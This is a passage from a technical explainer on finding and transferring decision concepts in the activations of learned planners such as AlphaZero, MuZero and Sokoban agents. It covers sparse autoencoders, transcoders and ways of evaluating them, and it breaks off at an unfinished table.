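# Compact and transferable decision concepts in the activations of learned planners

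## Learned planners and what would count as a decision concept

A learned planner is a trained neural network whose present choice depends on an internal representation of future actions or states. Such networks play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles and choose the path a car will follow. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every number it computes while making a choice, but the numbers are unlabeled, so even a complete record explains very little. To interpret the record, researchers who study decision concepts split the numbers into components, look for components that match something a person could describe (a threatened king, a box about to move left), and test whether changing a component changes the choice. Some then give the component to a simpler model or another agent to test whether it is useful there too.

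### Layers and activations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are the activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, in which the main body of the network has 20 layers. Each layer outputs 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, which makes 16,384 activations per layer and about 330,000 for a single chess position. A neuron is a single position in a layer's output. A channel is one of the 256 positions per square, taken across all 64 squares, and it forms a small map of the board.

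### Four kinds of learned planner

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how the network learns from games against itself and guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulated games. For each position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for every move, and a value, which is the predicted result. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the policy controls how broad the tree grows and the value controls how deep it grows. For example, if capturing a pawn loses the queen two moves later, the policy may still rank the capture first. The search then follows the capture, reaches positions with a poor value, and uses its remaining simulations on other moves.

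Leela Chess Zero follows the same design. The version that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Leela also plays well without search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran the policy network alone on the chess site Lichess, where it reached ratings of roughly 2,100 to 2,300. Some of Leela's planning happens in the search tree, which is ordinary software and needs no decoding. But Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network itself represents future moves before any outside search begins.

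AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learns a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions. A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden, or latent, state *s*⁰. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an imagined action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. A prediction function reads a policy and a value from any latent state:

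*s*⁰ = *h*(observations), (*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ), (*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

In an Atari game, the search can therefore ask what follows from "left, left, fire" without running the game at all.

This training rewards accurate predictions of policy, value and reward, so the latent state can lose any detail that does not help with those predictions. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) trained MuZero networks with an added decoder that tried to reconstruct the screen from the latent state. The decoder reconstructed Go stones accurately. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball was missing from the reconstructed image, although the agent scored about as well as one trained without the decoder (359 points against 383). The latent state may still hold information about the ball that the decoder failed to extract. *What model does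 MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland et al., 2023) compared predicted with actual rewards and found errors near zero over short horizons, larger errors over longer horizons, and still larger ones for action sequences that the agent would rarely choose. A search of the latent state for a list of objects may find little even if the agent plans well, so it is better to look for the distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

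A third kind of planner has neither a search program nor a built-in model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which carries its activations forward from step to step, to play Sokoban using only rewards from the game. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. The network solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps of training, and it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

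Guez and colleagues judged whether their network was planning by its behaviour: how well it generalised, how little data it needed, and whether extra thinking time helped. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This standard is more useful here because it gives researchers something to look for in the activations.

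The last kind of planner drives a car. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built one that takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction such as "turn left". It encodes these inputs as a single vector of 384 numbers, which it uses to generate a set of candidate trajectories. It then scores each one and selects the one with the best score. Near a red light, for example, one candidate might brake and another might continue through. Of the four kinds, this one fits the word "planner" most loosely, because the network compares possible futures for its own car but has no step that simulates how other drivers would respond.

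### Concepts as directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that keeps its identity across contexts. It need not have a name in any human language. A decision concept is, more narrowly, a component of the activations that matches a describable property of the situation or the plan and changes the agent's choice when altered.

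What would such a component look like? The most common working assumption is that it is a direction. Picture the activations of one layer as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed recipe, so much of this neuron and so much of that one. On the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector *h* for an input is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions φ:

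*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each α gives the strength of one concept on that input. If this holds, concepts are easy to read and edit. Projecting *h* onto a concept's direction gives roughly its strength, and adding or subtracting some of that direction changes the strength. A linear probe is a linear model that learns such a direction from labelled examples.

Probe results depend heavily on which concept is tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's. The activations represented the board from the point of view of the player to move.

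Some concepts are not represented linearly. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Lee and colleagues list other curved cases. They conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. Barez and colleagues treat the linearity hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems about right for planners, where the assumption has to be tested in each new network.

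Even if concepts are directions, those directions often don't line up with individual neurons, so a researcher can't rely on going through the neurons one at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed one reason, using a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

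In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 31% on each of its neighbours, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. This does little harm when features are rarely active together, since later processing can filter out weak readings. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*, even though only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other.

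Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Some neurons must then represent several features, since five features, for example, cannot each have their own neuron if there are only two. Superposition is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. As Barez and colleagues point out, superposition is proven in toy networks but remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons can mix concepts for other reasons too. Whether superposition occurs in a particular planner therefore needs to be checked.

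### One box and four claims

In a hypothetical Sokoban level, the agent stands above a box whose target is two squares to the box's left. The agent must walk around to the box's right side and push twice. A researcher finds a direction in the activations at the box's square and labels it "push this box left". That label could stand for any of four claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

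The weakest claim is that the information is present. The researcher trains a probe on many boards, then tests on new ones whether it picks out the boxes that the agent later pushes left. High accuracy alone is not enough, because the activations are computed from the board. They cannot contain anything about the later pushes that the board did not, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the answer itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore includes comparison with what the input alone would allow in its definition of a finding. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. McGrath and colleagues added a second control by training their probes to predict random numbers. A good result shows that the network has put the information into an easily readable form.

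A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, and testing it requires changing the activations. If the researcher adds the direction at a box the agent was about to push upwards, the agent should go round to the right and push left. Removing it from a box that was due to go left should prevent that push. A random change of the same size should do neither; otherwise the edit may only be disrupting the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image networks that count objects, found places in the final layer where probes could recover the count accurately but swapping the activations no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, it found places where swaps flipped the answer but probes recovered little. Information can also affect the output without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues found chess positions in which Leela's network represents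 the winning line and that representation measurably affects the output, yet the final output still favours another move.

To test whether a few components suffice, a researcher can keep "push this box left" and a handful of others, blank out the rest, and see if the agent still solves the level. Steering with one direction does not show that a few components suffice, because the same plan may also be represented in many other directions that the researcher never examined. Barez and colleagues make this point about language models, where a direction that controls refusal may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives some reason for optimism in Sokoban, since it reports that many single channels directly represent the tendency to move in a particular direction. But a researcher may choose the wrong components to keep.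 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a direction known to affect behaviour and asks whether the sparse components most closely aligned with it carry the effect, which alignment alone does not guarantee.

The most ambitious claim is that the components also work in other networks. Transfer is difficult because a direction is a list of coordinates specific to one network. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which an invertible linear transformation scrambles a layer's output and the weights that follow are changed to undo it. The new network behaves identically, but its coordinates are all different, so the original network's direction for "push this box left" would be meaningless in it. It is an open question whether separately trained networks learn matching representations. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for weak universality, the idea that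 such networks converge on similar algorithms, and less for strong universality, the idea that the representations themselves converge.

So transfer usually needs some translation, which may mean passing on a description of what the component measures, or a set of example boards, instead of the vector itself. But a second agent might do better with a "push left" label because the label is good advice about Sokoban, even if the first agent never acted on it. Successful transfer therefore shows that a component is useful, but testing whether the original network uses it still requires an intervention on that network.

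### What "simpler model" can mean

Much of the interest in transfer comes from the hope of moving a planner's competence into something easier to inspect. Researchers use "simpler model" to mean at least four different things.

A linear readout, the simplest model, multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results. McGrath and colleagues used one to try to predict AlphaZero's value output from human chess concepts, and found that material dominated early in training while king safety and mobility became important predictors only later. A decision tree or other small policy chooses actions by rules that a person can follow, such as "if this box should go left and the agent is standing to its right, move left." Both are easy to read, but if their inputs come from the large network's activations, that network still has to run, and it may already have done most of the difficult computation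 before the simple model starts.

A smaller network avoids this if it takes the board or camera image as input and uses the teacher's concepts only during training. It needs less compute to run, but it is not necessarily easier to understand.

An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the same network saved partway through training. McGrath and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps of a million-step training run. A checkpoint has the same number of layers and weights as the finished network, so it is simpler only in that it plays worse. It also shares the finished network's design and part of its training history, which probably makes it easier to teach than an unrelated network. Teaching a concept to an earlier checkpoint can therefore show that the concept is learnable, but not that it would fit into a smaller model.

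## Methods for splitting activations into sparse components

A linear readout or a decision tree can only use components that somebody has already extracted. To extract them, a researcher runs the planner on many inputs, records one layer each time, and stacks the recordings into a matrix *A* with one activation vector per row. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that four common methods then solve versions of the same problem:

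minimise ‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖²

The columns of *V* are directions in activation space and together form the dictionary. Each row of *U* is a code that specifies how much of each direction is needed to rebuild one activation vector. The methods place different constraints on *U* and *V*, which largely determine the kind of component each method produces.

### Principal components, clusters and non-negative factors

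Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, requiring them to have length one and be at right angles to each other. No other set of the same size gives a lower squared reconstruction error. But almost every input uses every direction, in positive or negative amounts, so a single component rarely represents a single concept. PCA can also miss a concept that is present in every example, since a constant adds nothing to the variance. And it cannot return more directions than the layer has neurons, so it cannot undo superposition.

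K-means clustering goes to the other extreme and allows only one active component per input. It finds a set of cluster centres and approximates each activation vector by the nearest one. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) applies it to agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. Each agent's encoder turns a position into a vector of 128 numbers, and k-means sorts these vectors into 64 clusters, so each position is assigned exactly one concept. This is easy to interpret but inefficient when properties combine freely. Ten independent yes-or-no properties need only ten directions, but k-means might need a separate cluster for each of their 1,024 combinations.

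Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the codes or the directions, so it builds each activation from parts that cannot cancel each other. McGrath and colleagues used it on AlphaZero. They treated each square of the board as a separate row of 256 numbers, which gave 640,000 rows from 10,000 positions, and extracted 36 factors from each of the 20 layers. Because every row belongs to a square, each factor can be drawn as a map over the board. One factor in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach by a short diagonal move. Another, in layer 3, tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained, possibly because 36 was the wrong number or because the factors represented something too complex to recognise on a board.

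Fel and colleagues measured the tradeoff on several image classifiers. These are their results for one of them, ResNet-50:

| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Share of zeros in the codes | Instability across data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | no negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | one active component | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

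Pravetz found k-means less stable in Go than Fel and colleagues' results suggest. Three runs on the same data with different random seeds agreed only weakly about which positions belonged together (an adjusted Rand index of 0.214, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement). Fel and colleagues instead compared the cluster centres, which can stay close together from run to run while many inputs near the borders switch clusters. Membership also matters to anyone who wants to transfer "concept 16" to another agent.

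### The sparse autoencoder

Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many more directions in its dictionary than the layer has neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as:

encoder: *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀(*x* − *b*ₚᵣₑ) + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

decoder: *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*ₚᵣₑ

loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The encoder scores the activation vector *x* against every feature in the dictionary, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. The vectors *b* are learned offsets. The loss penalizes the squared reconstruction error and, through the L1 term, the sum of the scores. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction.

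The aim is to have few active features, but their count (L0) does not change when a score moves slightly, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Penalising the sum of the scores (L1) does provide a gradient, but the penalty also grows with each feature's strength. If one feature of true strength *a* is present, the SAE minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*. The minimum is at *z* = *a* − λ/2, so the score understates the feature's strength. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello games. They reduced this shrinkage by gradually lowering the exponent on each score from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count.

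The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the scores sparser. Halving every score and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual fix is to hold each decoder direction at length one.

Gao and colleagues avoided the penalty altogether. Their TopK version keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

*z* = TopK(*W*ₑₙ꜀(*x* − *b*ₚᵣₑ)), loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

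L0 is now simply *k*, which the researcher chooses in advance, and nothing pushes the surviving scores towards zero.

### An example by hand

In this example, a layer has three neurons and the activation vector *x* = (1, 3, 2). The dictionary has four directions of length one. To keep the arithmetic short, the offsets are zero and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with *x*.

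| Feature | Direction | Score | Code, *k* = 1 | Code, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With *k* = 1, the reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting this from *x* leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 2), so the squared error is 0.64 + 0.36 + 4 = 5. With *k* = 2, feature 3 adds (0, 0, 2), which makes the reconstruction (1.8, 2.4, 2) and reduces the squared error to 1. Adding a third feature would reduce the error to 0.

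Adding features can also increase the error. A second vector, (1.8, 2.4, 0), is exactly three times feature 1, so the error is zero with *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, feature 4 is also included because it overlaps with feature 1 and scores 1.44, and the error rises to about 2.07. A trained encoder can learn weights that reduce such false readings, but a fixed *k* still uses the same number of features for simple and complicated inputs.

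### Letting the number of features vary

BatchTopK relaxes this requirement. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) pools the scores from a batch of *n* inputs and keeps the *n* × *k* largest, regardless of which inputs they come from. If the two vectors above form a batch and three scores are kept, those are 3 and 2 from the first vector and 3 from the second, which leaves errors of 1 and 0. On activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, the BatchTopK SAE used a single feature for some inputs and more than 80 for others, and it reconstructed the activations better than TopK did at the same average sparsity. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling, since the code for one input should not depend on the other inputs in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same scheme.

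JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. Suppose a feature scores 1.0 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU leaves the 0.3 in place. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the 1.0 to 0.7. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 1.0 unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train JumpReLU with a penalty on L0 itself. Because a small change in the threshold usually has no effect on a given input, they estimate its average effect from the inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The drawback is that the researcher has to try several penalty sizes to reach a desired L0.

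### Dead features and missing concepts

Under TopK, a feature that never reaches the top *k* takes no part in the reconstruction, gets no gradient, and so stays out for good. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired on 10 million tokens (words or word fragments). Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. They made two changes: they started training with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss. This takes the error that the live features leave behind, *e* = *x* − *x̂*, and asks the highest-scoring dead features to rebuild it:

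total loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*e* − *ê*‖²

Here *ê* is an estimate of the reconstruction error made from dead features, typically 512 of them, and α is a small weight such as 1/32. This term gives the dead features a gradient that trains them to represent what the dictionary is missing. In the largest SAE, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead.

A feature that is not dead can still be misleading. A chess SAE might have one feature for "king in check" and another for "king in check from a knight". Because a knight check is always a check, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by keeping the general one silent whenever the specific one fires. A researcher who reads the general feature as "in check" will then miss every knight check. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, called absorption,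 in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one fired on female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, its counterpart did not fire on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" feature fired instead. Larger dictionaries may also split a general concept into fragments, or merge two independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single "red triangle" feature.

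Their Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction error at several dictionary sizes *m*:

loss = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖² + α*L*ₐᵤₓ

where *x̂*ₘ uses only the first *m* features and *L*ₐᵤₓ is the auxiliary loss against dead features. The earliest features have to manage without the later, more specialised ones, so they gain nothing by leaving gaps for them. In a synthetic test with known parent and child features, this SAE recovered both, while a standard one silenced the parent whenever a child was active. The price was slightly worse reconstruction.

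Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Matryoshka SAE features still vary between training runs and between sparsity levels. They retrained an SAE of about 65,000 features seven times on the language model Gemma-2-2B, each time carrying over only the encoder directions of the features that mattered most to the model's predictions. This left a core of 197 features that could be reused in new SAEs with different sparsity levels. This is transfer between SAEs trained on the same network, which is much easier than transfer between networks.

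### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. It does not describe how the layer computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately:

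loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The advantage shows up when a researcher traces one feature's effect on another. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the effect passes through many neurons whose response depends on the input, so a link found on one example may not hold on the next. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature *i* to a later feature *j* at the same token is

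*z*ᵢ × (decoder direction of *i* · encoder direction of *j*)

Only *z*ᵢ depends on the input, so the product in brackets can be computed once from the weights. Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each method, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The main risk is that a transcoder may approximate the original layer's output through a different computation.

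*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the method by letting a feature contribute to the outputs of several layers and having all layers share one budget of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoders to look for planned words in the Qwen-3 language models.

### What changes when the data come from a planner

Most of these methods were developed on photographs or text. To apply them to a planner, the researcher has to decide what counts as one activation vector. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained TopK SAEs on single squares. Each square has 32 numbers per layer, so a 10×10 board gives 100 vectors per layer. The network applies the same weights at every square, so "box moves left" probably has the same direction wherever the box stands, and one feature can cover the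 whole board. An SAE trained on the whole board's 3,200 numbers as one vector might need a separate copy of the feature for each square.

A drawback of working square by square is that a single square's activations may not capture a property of the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the network's value estimate. Probes on the whole board explained 97.7–99.7% of its variance, depending on the layer, while probes on single squares explained 41.0–79.2%. Working by square also assumes that the numbers stored at a square are about that square. McGrath and colleagues call this a strong assumption because AlphaZero's design encourages it but doesn't enforce it, and some of the Sokoban features were one square away from the object they tracked. The driving planner of Gagvani and colleagues avoids the issue because it compresses the whole scene into a single vector.

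Samples from one episode also resemble each other. A Sokoban level can last 120 steps, which gives up to 12,000 single-square vectors, but the walls never move and most of the floor looks the same from one step to the next. The SAE's training data is therefore far less varied than the same number of independent samples would be. If a researcher picks test vectors at random from the same episodes, many will be near copies of training vectors, and reconstruction will look better than it would on new levels. Holding out whole levels for testing avoids this.

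Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that the standard SAE objective treats successive activations as independent and assumes that each needs about the same number of features. In language models, they found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. If an SAE is allowed too few active features for such data, it may represent two nearly identical activations with different sets of features. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that the past predicts and a part that is new, and applies the sparse code only to the new part. This could be a problem for planners, because a plan that stays the same for ten moves is highly predictable from the past, so much of it would probably be left out of the sparse code.

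The last difficulty is that a plan spans more than one state. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. In the Sokoban network that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines, a strong activation at a square means that a box will be pushed in a certain direction when it reaches that square. A route of five pushes is therefore spread over five squares. An SAE trained on single squares can return "push left from here" but has no feature for the whole route, so the researcher has to join the steps afterwards. Other methods use data that already contains sequences. Contrastive SAEs train on pairs of game continuations, and a convex-optimisation method applied to AlphaZero searches for a direction that separates the states along a chosen continuation from those along a rejected one.

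## Sparsity against explained variance

Whichever method produces a sparse code, researchers usually judge it by two numbers: how many features it uses and how well it rebuilds the activations. L0 is the average number of active features. For *n* activation vectors *x*ᵢ with codes *z*ᵢ,

L0 = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*z*ᵢ‖₀

where ‖*z*ᵢ‖₀ counts the non-zero entries in a code. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from guessing the mean activation *x̄* every time:

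explained variance = 1 − Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than the mean scores 0. The vector (1, 3, 2) from the worked example has a squared length of 14. If the mean activation is zero, a reconstruction with one active feature (error 5) explains 64% of that squared length, and one with two active features (error 1) explains 93%.

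### Reading the curve

With a fixed dictionary, the smallest error that a code with at most *k* active features can reach is

*E*ₖ(*x*) = min ‖*x* − *W*_dec *z*‖², subject to ‖*z*‖₀ ≤ *k*

Any code within a limit of *k* active features is also within a limit of *k* + 1, so *E*ₖ₊₁ can't be larger than *E*ₖ. A trained encoder sometimes misses the best code, which is how an extra feature raised the error in one of the earlier examples, but on average the fit improves with more active features.

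Researchers plot explained variance against L0 as a curve, usually training a separate SAE for each point. Two SAEs are comparable only at the same L0, so work on Othello models compares them at equal sparsity, while a Sokoban study covers a range of sparsity levels.

A larger dictionary raises explained variance at every level of sparsity, because it is more likely to contain a feature that closely fits the input. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that fit on the image model DINOv3 kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more features to be active, and concluded that fit alone cannot rank methods. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry per recorded activation reconstructs every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it is only a list of the data. The gains can stop being useful well before that point. Martin-Linares and Ling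 note that larger SAEs reconstruct better, but their scores on downstream tasks often level off or fall.

The curve can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose two perpendicular concepts of strength 1 occur together in 80% of inputs and one at a time in the other 20%, and the code can use only one feature per input. A dictionary with one direction per concept misses one concept whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.8. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs the pair perfectly and has an error of 0.5 when either concept occurs alone, for an average of 0.1. The mixed direction has the lower error, although it matches neither concept.

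Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With the code limited to 5 active features, the trained SAE mixed features together but had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the correct features. In a smaller test, training that started at the correct dictionary moved away from it when L0 was only slightly too low (1.8 instead of 2). Too high an L0 also produced mixed features, though many others stayed correct. To help choose L0, they suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap, since the overlap was smallest at the true L0 in their synthetic data.

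*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves a more general version. Under its simplifying assumptions, if the best SAE at a given sparsity mixes concepts, any SAE with one concept per feature needs more active features to match its error. How many more depends on how often concepts occur together. They probably often do in a planner, since a plan to push a box left nearly always comes with a plan to stand on its right.

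### A small direction that settles the move

Explained variance weights all variance equally, whether or not it affects the network's output. Suppose an agent's activations vary along just two directions. A "clock" direction tracks how long the episode has lasted, has a variance of 99 and doesn't affect the agent's choice. A "left–right" direction is +1 when the agent should go left and −1 when it should go right, so its variance is 1 if the two are equally common. Keeping only the clock direction explains 99% of the variance but loses the decision, which depends entirely on the remaining 1%.

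Real networks can be lopsided in this way, though less extremely. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two properties of its input, a simple linear one and a highly non-linear one. The network learned both reliably, and its last step read each one out in the same way, with a linear classifier. Yet just before that step, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), measured these shares by regressing the activations on each property. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first, so part of it came from learning order. If planners behave similarly, "this piece is under attack" may account for much more variance than "this capture loses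 the queen in two moves".

Rarity causes a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Each SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. A concept that matters in one chess position in ten thousand contributes very little to explained variance, even if it decides the game there.

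### Measuring what happens to the choice

A more direct test replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the outputs. For a policy π over actions *a*, one common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) log [π(*a* | *x*) / π(*a* | *x̂*)]

The divergence is zero when the action probabilities stay the same. Suppose the agent above goes left with probability 0.9 when the left–right value is +1, 0.1 when it is −1, and 0.5 when it is zero. The clock-only reconstruction always gives a probability of 0.5, so its divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The reconstruction that explains 1% of the variance has a divergence of zero.

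Task return, the score over a whole episode, is stricter in some ways and more lenient in others. One wrong push in fifty barely moves the average divergence but can lose a Sokoban level. A switch between two equally short routes changes the policy a lot and costs nothing. To put return on a scale, a researcher can use the mean activation as the floor:

share of return kept = (*R*_reconstruction − *R*_mean) / (*R*_original − *R*_mean)

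Suppose the intact agent solves 99% of levels, but only 19% when the layer's activations are replaced with their mean and 79% when they are replaced with reconstructions. The reconstruction then keeps (79 − 19)/(99 − 19), or 75%, of the return that depends on that layer.

The explained variance a reconstruction needs depends on the task. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations step by step and found that image classification was essentially unaffected down to an explained variance of about 0.8, whereas depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. Even at equal explained variance, two reconstructions can preserve different information. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves this with two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction distorts only the first coordinate and the other only the second. Both have a squared error of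 0.25 and an L0 of 1, but only the first impairs a linear readout of the first coordinate.

Deshpande then added a term to the SAE loss that protects linear readouts. On GPT-2 Small, this reduced the damage to readouts by 10.6–11.4% without worsening the reconstruction. The new SAEs also passed a test of the model's average output on ordinary text, but they did worse than standard SAEs on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. An average over all of a planner's states could hide a similar failure in the few states where the choice matters.

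The nearest example from an agent is *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains an SAE on the policy of a game-playing agent. Its loss adds a term for the agent's action scores ℓ, before they become probabilities:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + β‖*z*‖₁ + α‖*G*(*z*) − ℓ‖²

Here *G* is a new linear readout that predicts the scores from the sparse code, and α is 0.1. This pushes the code to keep information about the choice even where it has little variance. But because *G* is trained alongside the SAE, accurate predictions from *G* don't guarantee that the agent's own later layers would make the same choice from *x̂*.

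### Sparse but not compact

A code with few active features can still take a lot of space. In the Sokoban network described earlier, each square has 32 numbers per layer. Suppose an SAE describes them with a dictionary of 512 features, 8 of them active. Someone who receives the 8 strengths also has to know which features they belong to. There are C(512, 8) possible sets, and naming one of them takes

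log₂ C(512, 8) ≈ 56.6 bits

before any strengths are stored. With 8 bits for each number, the totals are:

| Description of one square | Naming the features | Strengths | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
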